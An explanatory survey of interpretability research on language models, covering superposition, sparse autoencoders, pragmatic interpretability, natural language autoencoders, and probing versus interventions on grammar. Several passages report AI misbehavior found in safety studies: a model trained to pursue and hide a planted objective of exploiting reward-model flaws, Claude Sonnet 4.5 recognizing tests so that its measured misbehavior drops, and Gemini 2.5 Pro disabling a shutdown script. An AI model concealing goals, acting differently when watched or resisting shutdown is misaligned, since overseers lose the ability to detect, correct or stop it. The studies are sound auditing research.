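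Polysemantic neurons can also look as if they had one meaning. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT in 2021 with several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme within another, which they called an interpretability illusion. A researcher who used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label. The illusion also occurred with combinations of neurons, so interpreting directions instead of single neurons does not remove the problem.

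In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which they called superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. If most features are absent most of the time, it can give each one its own direction and let the directions overlap. Two neurons can hold three features in this way, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

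Suppose the features are "plural subject", "French text" and "chemical formula". To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. When only the plural subject is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If the plural subject and French text occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right features at half strength. If all three occur together, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the network can't recover any of them. Hinton and colleagues found the same limit in 1986 with large overlapping zones, which also worked only when few things were present at once.

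The first neuron in this example is positive for plural subjects and negative for the other two features, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who studied it alone, even though the network has three clean features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the explanation, researchers might recover the features by finding the directions. They popularized sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this purpose in 2023 and 2024. An SAE rewrites an activation h as a sum of learned directions d_k, each multiplied by a strength f_k that cannot be negative:

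ĥ = Σₖ fₖdₖ

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths from h, to make this quantity small over a large number of recorded activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the use of many features. The SAE usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, so without the penalty it could rewrite an activation in countless ways. In the two-neuron example, h = (−1, 1.73) is twice d₂. Because the three directions add up to zero, h also equals d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which uses only the French text feature. The penalty also introduces a small error because it pulls every strength toward zero. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for d₂ is 1.9 instead of 2.

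For the example sentence, a researcher would hope to find one feature that switches on for plural subjects and stays on through "cabinet". Setting it to zero should weaken the model's preference for "open". Saphra and Wiegreffe stress that SAE features need such causal tests, which are resource-intensive, and that SAEs assume features are linear and naturally sparse. A feature with a sensible label might not affect the verb, and even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce readable features.

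SAEs give up the neuron as the unit of explanation, in line with Hinton and colleagues, since every feature is a pattern over many neurons and every neuron contributes to many features. Distributed alignment search also gives up the neuron, but it looks for the part of the activations that carries a variable the researcher has named, whereas an SAE is trained without a hypothesis. SAEs are otherwise close to Barlow's doctrine, because their designers assume that better-chosen units will each have a single meaning and that a few active units out of a very large number will describe any input. If a network used its distributed code the way Hinton and colleagues described, with the meaning in the whole combination and no underlying units with single meanings, an SAE would still return a list of features that could mislead researchers.

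### Circles and curves

Some content does not fit on separate directions. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. The days are about 51 degrees apart, so a model can work out what day comes two days after Saturday by rotating about 103 degrees, to Monday. When they changed an activation's position on the circle, the models' answers to such questions changed accordingly. The circle needs two dimensions, and neither has a meaning of its own. An SAE could assign each day a separate feature, but a list of seven features would not show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday.

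Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that several language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for the size of the number with circles for properties that repeat, such as the last digit. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represented the number of characters already on the line as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions. Each SAE feature they found responded to a range of counts, and neighboring ranges overlapped, much like the zones in Hinton and colleagues' analysis. A single feature indicated roughly how long the line was, while the shape of the curve explained how the model compared that length with the limit.

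Grammatical number in English has only two values, so a curve is less necessary to represent it, and Schiffman could reverse a model's choice of verb by flipping a single direction.

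## Practical usefulness as the test of an explanation

Researchers who disagree about whether to describe a network in neurons, sparse features or curves can still ask which description is most useful for a task. Those who make this their standard accept an explanation only when it helps people perform a task better than the best method that doesn't use one. An account of how a model handles "The keys to the cabinet open the door" might help an engineer predict which sentences will make the model wrongly write "opens", or prevent that error without making the model's other writing worse. If adding "check that each verb agrees with its subject" to the prompt worked just as well, the account would not meet the standard.

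The case for judging explanations by their practical usefulness is that the outcome of a task doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. Scores for the explanation itself are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how its team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reducing their reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but the team could not say what a smaller, still imperfect error meant, or how small it had to be before an SAE became useful.

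### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers often called a model interpretable because it looked that way to them. They sorted tests of interpretability by how closely each resembles real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their actual work, such as diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the size of a decision tree, and involves no people.

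For an account of how a model handles verb agreement, an application-grounded test might measure whether professional editors catch more of the model's errors when they have the account. A human-grounded test might have volunteers predict whether the model will write "open" or "opens". A functionally grounded test might count the attention heads in the circuit. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such measures, which need no human subjects, most appropriate once tests with people had validated them. By their definition, circuit faithfulness, interchange intervention accuracy and SAE reconstruction error are all functionally grounded.

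In 2023, Casper and colleagues argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether the tools find faults. They planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause wrong answers) in an image classifier and tested whether existing tools could reveal them. Because they had chosen the triggers, they knew what the tools should find. They tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence the classifier's answer. These often failed to identify the trigger, even in images that contained it.

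### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, several groups applied the same reasoning to SAEs. Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, built AxBench to compare methods on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. AxBench tests concept detection, which means identifying texts that contain a concept, and steering, which means making the model bring the concept into its answers.

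Each method's score for concept detection was the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. One of the best and simplest methods was the difference in means, which is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. It scored about 0.94 on average, and SAE features scored about 0.70.

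For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat the concept in gibberish. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, higher than every method that changed activations. Sparse autoencoder features scored under 0.2.

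The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage, because the difference in means used labeled examples of each concept, while the SAE features were chosen by their automatically written descriptions. When Wu and colleagues also used labeled examples to choose the SAE features, the detection score rose to about 0.92. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported later in 2025 that many features that respond to a concept have little effect on what the model writes. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective, bringing it close to methods trained on labeled examples. AxBench is therefore good evidence against the usual way of choosing SAE features, but weaker evidence against SAEs themselves.

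Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs add anything to existing methods. On 113 datasets, they trained ordinary probes on a model's raw activations and other probes on a few SAE features. They included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels and test texts that differ from the training texts. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, once from the ordinary probes alone and once from the ordinary and SAE probes together. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but including them among the options did not consistently improve the results.

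Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar result in the same year, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a probe using a few readable SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests, where the SAE probes did clearly worse. They cite one counterexample, in which SAE features were better for detecting personal information, although they did worse when the text was only in English.

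In all these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Google DeepMind concludes that collecting examples of the concept works better in such cases, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across SAE features that seemed to track whether the model had any information about a person or place. Steering with these features made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could answer.

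### The search for a planted objective

A fair test of whether a method can discover something requires a known answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Then they taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

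Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The exercise shows that access matters, but four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference, and the successful teams may have relied more on the data than on the network's internals.

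Later work by Bricken and colleagues makes that suspicion more plausible. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the model and failed when it had been trained on data without the invented documents. Google DeepMind also points out that a small part of the training data was obviously suspicious, so some solutions were in effect elaborate searches through the documents. The training data of a real model might not contain anything so conspicuous for an auditor to find.

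### The pragmatic program

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up full reverse engineering as its goal. Nanda, who helped found the field, had already told Wiblin in an interview that its most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model whose solution would be evidence of progress toward that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

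The team's reasons for the change are mostly empirical. Larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, with no sign that the error will disappear. Backup components can compensate for ablated ones, which makes ablation experiments hard to interpret. Current models also generate long chains of sampled text and call other programs, and this is much harder to trace than the choice of a single word. The Google DeepMind team suspects that networks have some orderly structure that drives their main behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have barely begun to describe.

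One example of judging interpretability by its usefulness comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers ran it on a pair of contrasting prompts, computed a direction for "this is a test" from the difference in activations, and subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The researchers did not know in any detail how the model recognized tests, and sparse autoencoder features steered it no better than that direction.

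In another example, researchers did not need access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or comply. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, just as a programmer learns more from a debugger than from a program's printed messages. He also sees steady progress toward simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness. His group had trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections and a person can follow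 a whole circuit. Google DeepMind acknowledges progress on models built to be understood, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce the largest discoveries, though its members disagree about how much of it to support. It replies that too many researchers already prefer such work and that exploration should have a time limit. It recommends exploring for about two weeks and then looking for a prediction that could fail. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet result, explores for longer and uses tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team thinks this works for Lindsey's group because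 it is often the first to study a new model and has a good sense of which findings to pursue.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic soon produced a method that tests how far usefulness can go without an account of mechanism. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a way to turn "Claude's thoughts into text". The method itself appears in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

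‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that distance is 10 and the error is 3, the score is 0.7. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable descriptions, and in early experiments some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They then checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them or translating them into French, which lowered the scores only slightly.

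For the example sentence, an NLA might describe the activation at "cabinet" as "plural subject 'keys', verb expected next". A researcher could change this to "singular subject 'key'", reconstruct activations from both versions, and add the difference to the model's activation. If the description captured something the model uses, the model should now give "opens" a higher probability than "open". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese in the description, and the model then often rhymed on "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

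NLAs have also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user, long before the answer began and before any plausible clue in the question. The researchers then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

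Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the search for the planted objective with AI agents. Agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs didn't improve the success rate in any version of the test. This result meets the pragmatists' standard better than most because the test compared the NLA with other tools on a task with a known answer.

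The test has some weaknesses as a model of a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where colleagues had already found a feature for flaws in reward models. An NLA at a later layer mentioned particular flaws but never such flaws in general. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, ordinary search did well and the NLA added nothing.

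Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". No one can trace a phrase in its description back to part of the activation, and the verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Its descriptions often include false claims about the text the model has read. One description of a passage about Korean history, for example, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and so were claims that recurred at several words in a row. Researchers can check these claims by reading the passage, but they can't check claims about what the model believes in the same way.

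This matters most where NLAs seem most valuable, such as in detecting whether a model believes it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 held this belief, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it did. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from the belief, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. That is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, though not that any one description is true. The researchers suggest that asking the model afterward whether it was in a test might also work, but they prefer the NLA, chiefly because a model might answer dishonestly. By the standard of usefulness, a direct comparison of the two methods would be more persuasive than these reasons.

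### Usefulness, truth and transfer

In a 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that NLAs fail on both understanding and usefulness, because they give no traceable account of the network and a monitor that relies on them may report thoughts the model never had. He thinks this is typical of research that uses interpretability's resource-intensive tools but is judged against the results of simpler methods, since only work that improves a score survives. His objection about understanding is sound, but the one about usefulness is weaker, because the NLA helped agents find the planted objective, and researchers can use an unreliable description as a lead and test it by other means.

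A useful account can be false. An engineer who believed that a model makes verbs agree with the first noun would predict its behavior well on ordinary text, even if the model tracks the subject. A true account can also be useless for the chosen task. Lakretz and colleagues' account of the two units that store grammatical number is among the most complete explanations of agreement, but it would not help anyone write better prompts or detect harmful requests. Whoever chooses the task therefore helps decide which explanations count as good.

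Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behavior, or designing an input that should fool the model if the explanation is right. Such a test would favor the true account of agreement over the first-noun rule on "Under the papers the key is hard to find", where the first-noun rule predicts "are". The team also argues that studying activations is not inherently more rigorous than studying behavior, since both can mislead.

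The case for practical usefulness is less complete on when success will carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite the SAE probes that failed on unfamiliar data. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should generalize, and a researcher who had asked what it did determine could have expected the failure. Similarly, the clearer instruction in the shutdown experiment always worked on Gemini, but follow-up work by Palisade, a research organization, reported that it did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models.

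Google DeepMind agrees that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", would do very well on a poor benchmark and miss a careful liar. The team proposes to keep testing the method under different conditions and to change the task when results on it stop reflecting the goal. It adds that nobody can experiment on future models, so the most similar current models are the best guide. This is a good argument for using proxies, but repeated testing shows only where a method has worked so far. Joshi and colleagues want to know what would have to change for it to stop working.

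*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts the pragmatic view that explanations are simplified models for prediction and control, and asks for stricter controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights, where a probe on the activations could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. It recommends running every method on a randomized network as well as the trained one. Comparing a method with prompting would not reveal this problem, because it shows only which performs better, not whether the method's success depends on anything the network learned.

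The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of knowledge. A researcher who wants to detect plural subjects needs only a description of the activations that separates plural from singular cases. A researcher who wants to change the subject's number and nothing else has to isolate number from everything stored alongside it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective cannot say beforehand how much detail will be enough.

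## Do probes, behavioral tests and interventions agree about grammar?

Whether a language model represents and uses the structure of a sentence does not depend on what anyone hopes to do with the answer. For "The keys to the cabinet open the door", a probe can test whether the activations link "open" to "keys". A behavioral test can use a minimal pair to check whether the model prefers "open" to "opens", and an intervention can test whether changing the activations changes that preference. If the same ability produced all of these results, models that do well on one test should do well on the others.

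### A comparison of 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested whether models whose activations yield better parse trees also score higher on BLiMP's minimal pairs. The 32 open-weight models had up to 8 billion parameters and included versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma. Co-author Christopher Manning had introduced the structural probe with Hewitt in 2019.

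They trained three syntax probes on parsed newspaper sentences. The first was the structural probe. The orthogonal probe also predicts distances in the tree, but it may only rotate the activations and rescale each coordinate. The head-word probe picks out the word that each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of each link. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of correct links that a probe recovered in BLiMP's acceptable sentences (x) and the model's accuracy on the pairs (y). They then fitted a straight line, with every model as one point:

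y = β₀ + β₁x

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model whose probe recovered 10 percentage points more of the links got, on average, about 1.3 points more of the pairs right. The p-value was 0.117, so if there were no relation, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 12% of the time. The probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variance in accuracy between models (adjusted R² = 0.049).

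A positive slope would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a better model might have richer activations that help with everything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so that it learns as little as possible about grammar. The table gives each probe's slope, with the p-value in brackets. The p-values for single phenomena include a correction for testing 13 phenomena at once.

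| Probe | All of BLiMP | Anaphor agreement | Subject-verb agreement | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.165 (0.019) | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.046 (1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.173 (0.002) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.093 (1.0) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (0.998) | 0.102 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) | −0.120 (1.0) |
| Control | 0.127 (0.165) | 0.025 (1.0) | −0.343 (0.178) | 0.287 (0.009) |

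The only phenomenon on which any syntax probe predicted accuracy was anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" versus "Many girls insulted herself". Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe, which contains no information about syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about equally well. The syntax probe's match could therefore also be accidental.

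This is a reason for caution, but it does not fully explain the result. The control did not predict anaphor agreement, and the syntax probes' slopes stayed significant with the control in the same regression. Still, one success out of 13 is weak evidence that probes measure grammatical ability in general. Subject-verb agreement ought to depend on the syntax tree as much as anything in BLiMP, yet the structural probe's slope for it was slightly negative.

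### What a line through 32 models can show

The slope does not differ significantly from zero, but 32 data points are too few to rule out a relation. The slope and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The data are compatible with anything from a small negative relation to one in which 10 more points of probe accuracy go with 3 more points on BLiMP.

A larger problem is that comparing models can mislead us about what happens inside each one. Suppose every model uses its tree to choose verbs. A probe recovers 70% of the tree's links from one model, which scores 85% on BLiMP because it trained on more text, and 80% from another, which scores 82%. BLiMP scores would then fall as probe accuracy rose, although both models depend on the tree. The opposite error is also possible, since larger models might have tidier activations and better grammar without using those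 activations to get the grammar right.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran tests within each model, which avoid this problem. For agreement, they call the link between the subject and its verb the critical edge. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it joins "prints" to "aggravate". They checked, sentence by sentence, whether the structural probe recovered this edge and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. They used four difficult sets, two for agreement and two for sentences with a question word. On three of the four, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. If a probe and a model were each right half the time, independently of each other, they would match 50% of the time.

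They also compared whole trees and found only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets in which at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

These within-model results are the strongest part of the study, but in the 21 models that read only from left to right, the probe is applied after the behavior it is compared with. It uses the activation at "aggravate", while the model has to choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" earlier, at "vase". A probe applied at "vase" might match the model's behavior better.

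Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions because, they say, there was no correlation whose cause they could investigate. This is not a strong reason, because a property can be essential in every model without explaining why one model outscores another, and only an intervention would show that it is essential. Their conclusion that probing accuracy fails to predict behavior is sound for these probes, but their data can't show whether the models use the trees.

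### Properties a network does not need

Other researchers had already shown that a network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence implies another. One version of the training data included only pairs in which both sentences had singular subjects, so the subject's number never varied and could not help with the task.

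A probe could still identify the subject's number in one recurrent network trained on the restricted data. On new sentences with singular and plural subjects, it was correct 78.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The results for tense were similar.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on subject number fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. But it stayed well above chance, and in an artificial task the networks encoded a property that varied at random. A probe that finds "plural" in a network's activations after "The keys to the cabinet" may therefore have found information left over from the word "keys". Ravichander and colleagues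 left transformers for later work, but one clear case in any network is enough to show that networks can encode information they don't need.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to intervene on BERT, reasoning that if a model uses a property, it should do worse once that property is removed. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, then removed the direction the probe relied on. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, removal leaves (0, 4). They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

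Removing so many directions can damage an activation whatever information those directions contain, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT then correctly guessed a hidden word from its context. Before any removal, it was right 57.0% of the time on the data for the first three properties and 57.7% on the data for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words right after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
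|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to the head word | 71.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 86.1 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Coarse parts of speech are the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information from the model, its word-prediction accuracy fell by about 24 points, compared with about 2 when they removed random directions. Accuracy recovered fully after they gave the model the correct tags and retrained its last step, so the removal had probably destroyed little else.

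Phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT, but removing them had little effect on its accuracy, and slightly improved it when the word was visible in the input. The experiment was inconclusive for grammatical relations, the property closest to "keys is the subject of open", because removing them erased nearly everything and random removal did equal damage.

Across the six properties, with the words visible, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, but phrase boundaries alone show that high decodability at the last layer does not guarantee use there. Elazar and colleagues removed the properties from that layer, after which only the final step of choosing a word remains. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did more damage, so BERT may have finished using them before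 the last layer.

Probing and removal also gave different results for where BERT handles parts of speech. Tenney and colleagues had used probes to map its layers and placed parts of speech in the early ones. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues could decode parts of speech accurately from every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, which may explain part of the difference.

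Elazar and colleagues caution that their method erases only what a linear probe can detect, that later layers sometimes recover it, and that a probe's direction may carry other properties that tend to occur with the target. A model that still performs well after the erasure might be using the same property in another form.

### Swapping the subject's number

Researchers who study agreement usually replace information instead of erasing it. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis to GPT-2 and two other transformers. They swapped a singular subject for its plural, or the reverse, and measured the change in the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's.

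For example, if swapping "key" for "keys" raises the ratio of "open" to "opens" from 0.02 to 20, the total effect is 999. In GPT-2, the total effects for adjacent subjects and verbs ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias in Vig and colleagues' study.

Prepositional phrases and relative clauses between subject and verb reduced the effect, but adverbs did not, even when they added the same number of words, so the kind of material mattered more than the distance. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently show larger effects, although larger models usually choose the right verb more often. A minimal-pair test records only which verb the model prefers, so it cannot detect differences in the size of the effect.

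Finlayson and colleagues then set single neurons to the values they would have had with the other subject. When the verb directly followed the subject, the neurons' effects grew steadily toward the upper layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers. They think this suggests two mechanisms, as Lakretz and colleagues had found in a recurrent network. The second peak roughly matches the layers where probes had found the most syntax in other models, so the two standards agree here. The models used similar neurons for similar sentence structures, though they had no training in grammar.

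*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B to a single attention head. The head writes a "subject number" signal into the residual stream at the last position, and a few neurons in the final layers read it. The signal is a direction in activation space, and changing a Spanish sentence's activation along the direction found in English flipped the number of the Spanish verb. The model therefore uses number information that can be decoded from its activations, and because the same direction works in both languages, the grammar of one language cannot fully explain it. But the signal appears late, as in Schiffman's experiment, so it reveals little about how Gemma works out which noun is the subject.

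*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models. Each model's circuits kept, on average, between 89.5% and 93.8% of its accuracy, but their connections differed from one set of sentences to the next. A difference between two agreement circuits is therefore weak evidence that two models work differently. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which covers 29 languages, analyzes only the items the models get right. This is sensible for finding the mechanism of successful agreement, but it leaves out the errors, where it would be easiest to recognize a model that has the structure and fails to use it.

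### Sentences with a gap

Agreement requires a model to track one property with two values. Questions and relative clauses depend more on structure. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the object of "liked" is missing from its usual place, and "who" supplies it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. If "that" replaced "who", the sentence would need an object such as "her" after "liked".

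Linguists have long studied what filler-gap constructions, such as questions and relative clauses, have in common. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald tested whether language models treat them alike. They used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction in a model's activations from all but one of the constructions, then intervened along that direction in the remaining one. If a direction learned from questions and relative clauses also changes a model's predictions for "It was the man that the boss scared", the model probably handles these constructions in a similar way. They concluded that the constructions share structure inside the models.

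Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, doubted that this evidence was enough, because different attention heads could produce similar activations and some of the words the earlier study tested had also appeared in training. They copied the outputs of individual heads between sentences, which requires no training. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads mattered most across seven filler-gap constructions. A control task about capital cities gave a different pattern.

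The learned direction failed on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, while the results from direct copying stayed the same. Kumon and Yanaka suspect that training had fitted the direction to the particular words. Their criticism applies to one way of looking for shared structure, and their result supports Boguraev and colleagues' conclusion using a different method.

They also tested how the intervention affected the model's behavior. Multiplying the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5 raised Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs or left it unchanged, with one small exception. It also raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement, but only in the sets where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates subject and verb, as in the keys example. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about sentence structure in general. They found no such shared mechanism for words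 like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation.

### Where the answers part

The wider literature has the same pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. About 85% of 147 studies that used probes reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial difference between phenomena. In behavioral tests, however, median BLiMP scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for quantifiers, limits on question words and several other phenomena that also involve meaning. Journals and conferences favor positive findings, which may inflate the success rate for probes, but a test that nearly always succeeds cannot explain why models do worse on some grammar. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

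The standards agree best about grammatical number. Probes can read it, models usually choose the right verb, and changing number in the activations changes the verb. The standards disagree about syntax trees, partly because the successful interventions and the failed predictions concern different things. A model could carry "plural" from "keys" to the verb without representing the rest of the tree in a form that a probe can read. In that case, Agarwal and colleagues' result and Ferrando and Costa-jussà's would both be true.

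An experiment could separate the possibilities by using the same models and sentences for every test, including sentences the models get wrong. Pythia would suit it, since *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) already compares agreement circuits across Pythia models of different sizes and random seeds. Researchers would train a probe at "cabinet", before the verb appears, to identify which earlier noun is the subject. They would then edit only the part of the activation the probe reads, so that it marks "cabinet" instead of "keys" as the subject, and compare the effect with a random edit of the same size.

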